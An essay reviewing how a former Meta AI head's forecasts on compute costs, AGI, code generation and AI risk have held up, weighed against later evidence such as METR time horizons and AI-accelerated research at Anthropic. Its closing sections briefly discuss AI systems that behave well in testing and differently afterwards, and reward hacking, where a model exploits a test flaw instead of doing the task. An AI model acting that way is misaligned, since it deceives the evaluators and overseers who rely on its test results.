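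Either explanation contradicts the idea that pretraining had reached its limit in 2019, or even in 2024, but neither shows how much of the gain came from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That graph would test Pesenti's worry about returns, because a steady fall over time could still hide diminishing returns if each step took far more compute than the last.

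### Efficiency

Pesenti's advice to make better use of computing has held up well. In 2022 he still thought the field was "kind of wasteful" in how it trained models. He was encouraged by Stable Diffusion, an image generator that came out soon after OpenAI's DALL-E and needed so little computing power that he could run it on his own computer.

Running models has since become much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The saving is mainly on inference, which made up most of Facebook's machine-learning bill in Pesenti's time.

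Training has also become more efficient, though probably more slowly. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

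The largest of these experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations, about as many as it took to train the ResNet image classifier in 2015. Training Grok 4 took roughly 50 million times more. The results also leave out anything the leading companies have kept secret. Still, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency is well short of the fivefold growth in compute, so developers spent more on training even as they became more efficient, rather than using efficiency mainly to save money.

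Developers also used computing power to find better methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they pay for a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people in the field suspect that this was because xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

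## His views on AGI, human-level AI and risk, and how they stand

Pesenti also told Wired that AI was very far from human intelligence. This claim doesn't depend on cost, since companies could pay for billion-dollar training runs and still fail to build a machine that thinks as well as a person. He explained his reasons over the following six months, mostly while attacking the term AGI.

### The argument against "AGI"

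LeCun had founded FAIR to pursue human-like intelligence, and OpenAI and DeepMind both named AGI as their aim. Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* that Pesenti hated the term. "I don't believe in AGI," he said. He preferred to talk about narrower goals, such as software that can transfer skills between tasks or learn from less data.

He told Turck that human intelligence isn't general at all, because it is biased and "customized to survival, humanity and our planet". He also disliked how many meanings people gave the term AGI. Some meant a machine that matches people, and others meant one that solves every problem or keeps improving itself, which he thought human-level AI would not necessarily do.

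Pesenti was right that human minds have gaps. Even the best chess players lose to computer programs. But AGI in the usual sense only has to match people across most mental tasks, which a machine could do without being fully general.

His later remarks also weaken the argument. In 2022 he told Weights & Biases that a Meta team had fed hundreds of millions of proteins to a language model, which could then predict what proteins do from very little labelled data. He could understand why such networks work for language and images, since people can handle those too, but people can't work out what a molecule does this way. The method seemed to him "generic even more than human intelligence". If so, human intelligence being specialised is a poor reason to expect machine intelligence to be.

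His preference for narrower goals has held up better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper described by Fortune (2026), divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. It proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on each one, because current models have a "jagged" profile. A single label such as AGI hides this unevenness.

In May 2020, after CNBC quoted unnamed AI researchers critical of Elon Musk, Pesenti wrote on Twitter that Musk did not understand AI. Musk replied "Facebook sucks" (Smith, 2020, *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*). Pesenti said his criticism was a personal opinion, but that LeCun and others at Facebook agreed. In another tweet, reproduced by the technology news site TNW, he called AGI "a meaningless concept".

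Meta later adopted the goal Pesenti had rejected. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the next generation of services required "building full general intelligence". Kahn (2024) recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble", and interpreted the announcement partly as a recruiting pitch. Zuckerberg had told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems.

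In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Meta's change of position is better evidence of how hard companies were competing for researchers than of whether AGI is a clear idea.

### How far away human-level AI is

In June 2020 Pesenti told Turck that nobody had a good idea when AI would match human intelligence, but that it would not happen in the next decade. The transcript then becomes confusing, because "It's going to happen in the next two or three decades" is followed by "It's going to take much longer."

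He probably meant that human-level AI would not arrive in two or three decades either, because otherwise the last sentence makes little sense. The transcript has at least one other apparent slip, where it says deepfakes will never be "a soft problem" and he almost certainly said "solved". But he may have meant that human-level AI would arrive by about 2050. He later spoke of a problem 30 years away, "when AI reaches AGI", though he may just have been describing other people's fears.

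Only the ten-year forecast is clear enough to test, and it runs until June 2030.

Pesenti also told Turck in 2020 that AI was 1 percent of the way to human intelligence, and he repeated this to Weights & Biases in 2022, even though he was "blown away" by the progress. He explained that as systems improve, researchers discover that intelligence is much broader than they had thought. That may be true, but his figure stayed the same through years of surprising progress, so it is a poor measure of how far AI has come.

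Even an accurate figure of 1 percent wouldn't mean that human-level AI was far off. If the figure doubled every year, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years, because 2^6.64 ≈ 100. If it rose by one percentage point every decade, it would take 990 years.

Pesenti thought that progress in AI was real. He disagreed with the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan, who argued that existing systems did not deserve the name AI. He also thought that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, overdid his criticism. He put himself "squarely in the middle" between Marcus and people enthusiastic about AGI.

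Experts still disagree widely about AGI. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. The following January, some of the field's best-known figures argued at the World Economic Forum about how close human-level AI was (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

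In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, with "The evidence is clear". Two months later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). As Pesenti had complained, people who use the same word for such different things can easily misunderstand each other. But Pesenti's own figure of 1 percent is hard to reconcile with what AI can now do, especially in software.

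### "A very smart auto-complete"

Pesenti left Meta in June 2022, after planning the reorganisation that broke up his team. According to Meta (2022), he had concluded that a central AI organisation could not work closely enough with the products. Most of his teams moved into product groups, and FAIR joined the research arm of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division. The announcement came a day after Meta's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said she was leaving, but Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported that the two were unrelated.

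Weights & Biases published its interview with him that December. He discussed GPT-3, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex but never mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, so he probably recorded the interview before then.

The interviewer, Lukas Biewald, could hardly believe how well code generation worked. Pesenti called it "super overstated" and described Codex as "a very smart auto-complete". He accepted that it would make programmers faster, but said there was "no way" it would put them out of a job.

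His main objection was accuracy. Code that is 99 percent accurate may sound good, but finding the remaining bug can be harder than writing the program from scratch. Suppose each line has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others:

- A 100-line program has no errors 37 percent of the time (0.99^100).
- A 1,000-line program has no errors about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000).

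This calculation assumes that the model writes the program once and a person checks it. Newer systems can run their code, see what fails and try again. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

In the same interview, Pesenti agreed with LeCun that reinforcement learning was losing importance, because a model learns very little from being told only whether it was right or wrong. But where a computer can check the answer, developers can give a model this feedback an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

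METR measures these gains by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

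METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is two working days for a person. It has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were still improving quickly. Even a two-hour task involves far more than finishing a line of code, so "auto-complete" no longer describes these systems.

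The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours would become 7 or 37.

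Pesenti's point about guarantees still stands, because a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. METR also warns that a long horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The people it tests are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. These are good reasons not to treat the time horizons as a refutation of his forecast about programmers' jobs, which also had no end date.

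Within a year of the interview, Pesenti was recruiting only developers who could use AI tools such as GPT and Copilot. "There's no reason not to use them," he said in *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech* (Fore and Suarez, 2023). He had founded Sizzle, an AI tutor that takes students through problems step by step. It relied partly on GPT-4, which by Altman's account had cost more to train than Pesenti once thought anyone could afford.

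In Silicon Republic's *Former Meta VP says AI has 'thrown a wrench' in education* (2024), he was still worried about an "accuracy challenge" and said that helping billions of users remember AI's limitations had to be a top priority. He seems to have said nothing publicly about AGI or his 2019 forecast since then.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Biewald had brought up code generation because he wondered whether AI was starting to help build the next generation of AI. Pesenti thought this was overstated too. In 2020 he had also argued that even human-level AI would not necessarily keep improving itself.

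The strongest evidence against him on the first point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

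Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

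A single doubling in research speed leads to runaway progress only if each faster generation of AI speeds up research again by a similar amount, which is a big assumption. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would rule this out, but that is much weaker evidence than several doublings in a row would be.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

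METR also found weaknesses in models' judgment in its November tests, Newsroom America reports. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes this kind of judgment, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply there because a computer can't easily check the answer.

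Pesenti may still be right that human-level AI would not have to keep improving itself. But he discussed self-improvement as something that might follow human-level intelligence, and AI now appears to speed up AI research at Anthropic even though it still lacks some of the skills of human researchers.

### Present and distant risks

Pesenti told Turck that AI already had "really, really critical issues". He said developers had to make systems less biased and more robust, so that a self-driving car would not suddenly leave the road. Users also needed enough control over a system, and had to understand what it was optimising and what data it used. Pesenti thought that work on these problems would also protect people "against potential side effects in the far future". He complained that Musk's talk of machines taking over distracted people from this work.

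In July 2020, Pesenti posted tweets that an app built on GPT-3 had generated from single-word prompts such as "women" and "holocaust". He called the model creative but "unsafe due to harmful biases", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 222*.

Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* reports that Altman replied that he shared the concern. He said OpenAI had started with a closed test partly to review safety before a full release, and had added a toxicity filter that was on by default.

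A few tweets can't show how often a model produces such text, but OpenAI's own tests supported Pesenti. In its GPT-3 paper, the company reported that the model described women more often by their appearance and consistently used less positive language about Black people. It also found that GPT-3 seemed less biased than smaller models, so scaling may have helped somewhat. Bias was still a problem in 2022, when Pesenti said image generators gave extremely stereotyped pictures for words such as "CEO" and "assistant". He thought it would be terrible to use them in products in that state.

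The main argument for working early on distant risks is that researchers may not have enough time if they wait until the danger is obvious. Nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to be hard to control, and finding a reliable way to control it could take many years.

Work on present problems may also fail to prepare them. Anyone can see what is wrong with a racist tweet, but a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards would be much harder to detect, and a toxicity filter would not help.

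Pesenti's view of risk depends heavily on his timeline. If human-level AI is 30 years away, researchers lose little by spending the next few years on bias and robustness, but if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, that would leave them very little time for anything else. Mowshowitz thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone. METR's measurements of research speed can't establish that, because they don't show what a much more capable system would do.

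Some problems that researchers now find in AI systems matter to both sides of the argument. When METR tests a model, it checks for reward hacks, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. A reward hack is a failure of control in an existing system, the kind of problem Pesenti wanted people to work on. It is also a small-scale example of what worries many people about more powerful AI, which could pursue a goal in ways its developers never intended. Research on reward hacking could therefore help with both current and future systems, as Pesenti expected. But researchers who followed his advice not to discuss machines taking over would have had one less reason to look for reward hacks.
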